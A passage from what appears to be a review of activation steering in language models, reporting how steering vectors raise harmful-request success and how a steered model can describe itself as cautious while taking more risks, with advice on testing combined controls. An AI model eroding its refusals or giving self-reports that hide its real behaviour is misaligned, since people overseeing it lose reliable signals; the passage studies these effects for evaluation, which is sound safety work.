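A strong correlation doesn't show that this one direction carries the whole effect, however. In Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, the researchers tested what happens after removing it from the vector. They compared this with removing a direction learned separately for each vector, which they chose to restore refusals while preserving the intended effect. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

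| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the known refusal direction reversed only 13% to 45% of the damage. Removing the learned direction reversed nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models, with little effect on harmless requests. The damage to refusals can therefore largely be separated from the attribute, at least for the three behaviours tested (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness). All of these results come from using one steering vector at a time.

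### What models say about themselves and what they do

The risk-taking study by Kocielnik and colleagues gives a reason not to rely on a steered model's self-descriptions to detect side effects, even though questionnaires are quick to run. They made steering vectors from four sources: instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular task, the model's own choices in such a task, descriptions of risk-taking people, and Big Five profiles that never mention risk. They then measured the model's behaviour in two tasks, one where it chooses how many cards to turn over and one where it chooses how far to pump up a balloon. They measured its self-descriptions with a general personality questionnaire and one about risky activities.

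The researchers also steered with eight random directions per model and expressed every effect in standard deviations of the random effects. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. These are the medians:

| Source of the vector | Change in behaviour | Change in self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |
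| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from the two kinds of description changed self-descriptions in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but never changed behaviour. Vectors from the model's own choices mostly changed behaviour and not self-descriptions. Vectors from task instructions seemed to change both, but when Kocielnik and colleagues removed superficial cues from them, such as a tendency to pick larger numbers, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

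A questionnaire could therefore show a large side effect where behaviour hasn't changed, or miss one where it has. Testing a single task isn't enough either, because vectors made from choices in one task kept only 7% of their effect in the other task. The study covers one attribute and single decisions, so results for honesty or sycophancy might differ.

Kocielnik and colleagues then mixed a vector that changes behaviour with one that changes self-descriptions, and rescaled the mixture to a fixed length so that the total push would not grow. When both vectors pointed towards the same level of risk, behaviour and self-description moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-description vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69% to 89% depending on the model), so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

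These percentages reflect only the direction of each change, so a tiny change counts as much as a large one. The researchers had also picked vectors with little effect on the other output, which favours a finding of independent control. Opposition was harder to achieve where the behaviour vector affected self-descriptions, and each additional standard deviation of that side effect lowered the rate by 3.8 percentage points. Removing the geometric overlap between the two vectors barely changed the rates, as with the Big Five vectors that Bhandari's team made orthogonal.

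### From one control to several

Kocielnik and colleagues show that two controls can act together fairly independently, but they measured only the two behaviours they meant to change. Other experiments with several controls also fail to measure effects on untargeted behaviour. Gurgurov's team and Ghasemi's team tested unrelated abilities, and Nguyen's team scored truthfulness, toxicity and bias while steering for all three. Ogasawara's team found that subtracting a sycophancy vector reduced warmth, but they could detect this only because warmth was also a target.

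The combined effect of several controls on untargeted behaviour has to be inferred, but for refusals it can be roughly estimated from the geometry. If two orthogonal steering vectors of length 1 each have a cosine similarity of −0.2 to the refusal direction, adding one moves the residual stream 0.2 away from refusal, and adding both moves it 0.4 away. The loss of refusals might be acceptable with either vector alone but not with both, even though the vectors are orthogonal to each other. If one vector had a similarity of +0.2 instead, the two shifts would cancel.

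The correction by Li and Kasneci may not work for combined vectors either. It removes a different learned direction from each vector, and the second vector may still contain the direction removed from the first. Correcting the combined vector would avoid this, but every combination would then need a new correction.

Most of the changes in SteeringSafety were harmful, which suggests that side effects on other behaviours will more often accumulate than cancel. If two controls each lower the same score by 4 points and the effects add, the score falls by 8. But side effects may not add, because the thresholds and saturation that make intended effects non-additive could also make the combined side effect larger or smaller than the sum.

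### Designing an adequate test

A test of several controls should run the model without steering, with each control alone, with each pair, and with the full combination that the product uses. Four controls require 1 + 4 + 6 + 1 = 12 conditions. Each control should keep the same strength in every condition that includes it, or the engineer will be unable to separate the effect of combining controls from the effect of weakening them. In every condition, the engineer should also score behaviours that no control targets, including refusals of harmful and harmless requests.

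Suppose the assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests without steering, 93% with the warmth vector, 94% with the vector against sycophancy, and 85% with both. The separate losses add up to 3 points, so the other 7 points of the 10-point drop come from the interaction between the vectors.

The test should also include a random vector, added at the same layers and scaled to the same length as the sum of the vectors it is compared with. If adding that vector alone lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 91%, about 4 of the 10 points lost with the pair may come from adding any vector of that length. Several random vectors are better than one, since a single vector could be unusually harmful or harmless. Random vectors are still a lenient comparison because many of them have little effect on later layers. Vectors for unrelated attributes, scaled to the same length, would be a stricter comparison.

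Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a simple change. With 110 prompts, a refusal rate near 90% has a standard error of about 2.9 points. An interaction combines four such rates, so its standard error is about 5.7 points if the errors are independent. A 7-point interaction could therefore easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the interaction's standard error falls to about 1.9 points, and running the same prompts in every condition should reduce it further.

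Testing many behaviours increases the risk of false positives. Comparing 11 steered conditions with the unsteered model on 18 datasets means 198 comparisons, and about ten would pass a 5% significance test even if steering had no effect. Siu and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons.

The prompts should include some that open the gates, and some tests should measure what the model does as well as what it says about itself. Siu and colleagues estimate that fully evaluating one steering setting takes one to three hours on one GPU for models with up to 8 billion parameters. At that rate, the 12 conditions would take 12 to 36 hours, and adding eight random vectors for each of the 11 steered conditions would bring the total to between 100 and 300 hours.
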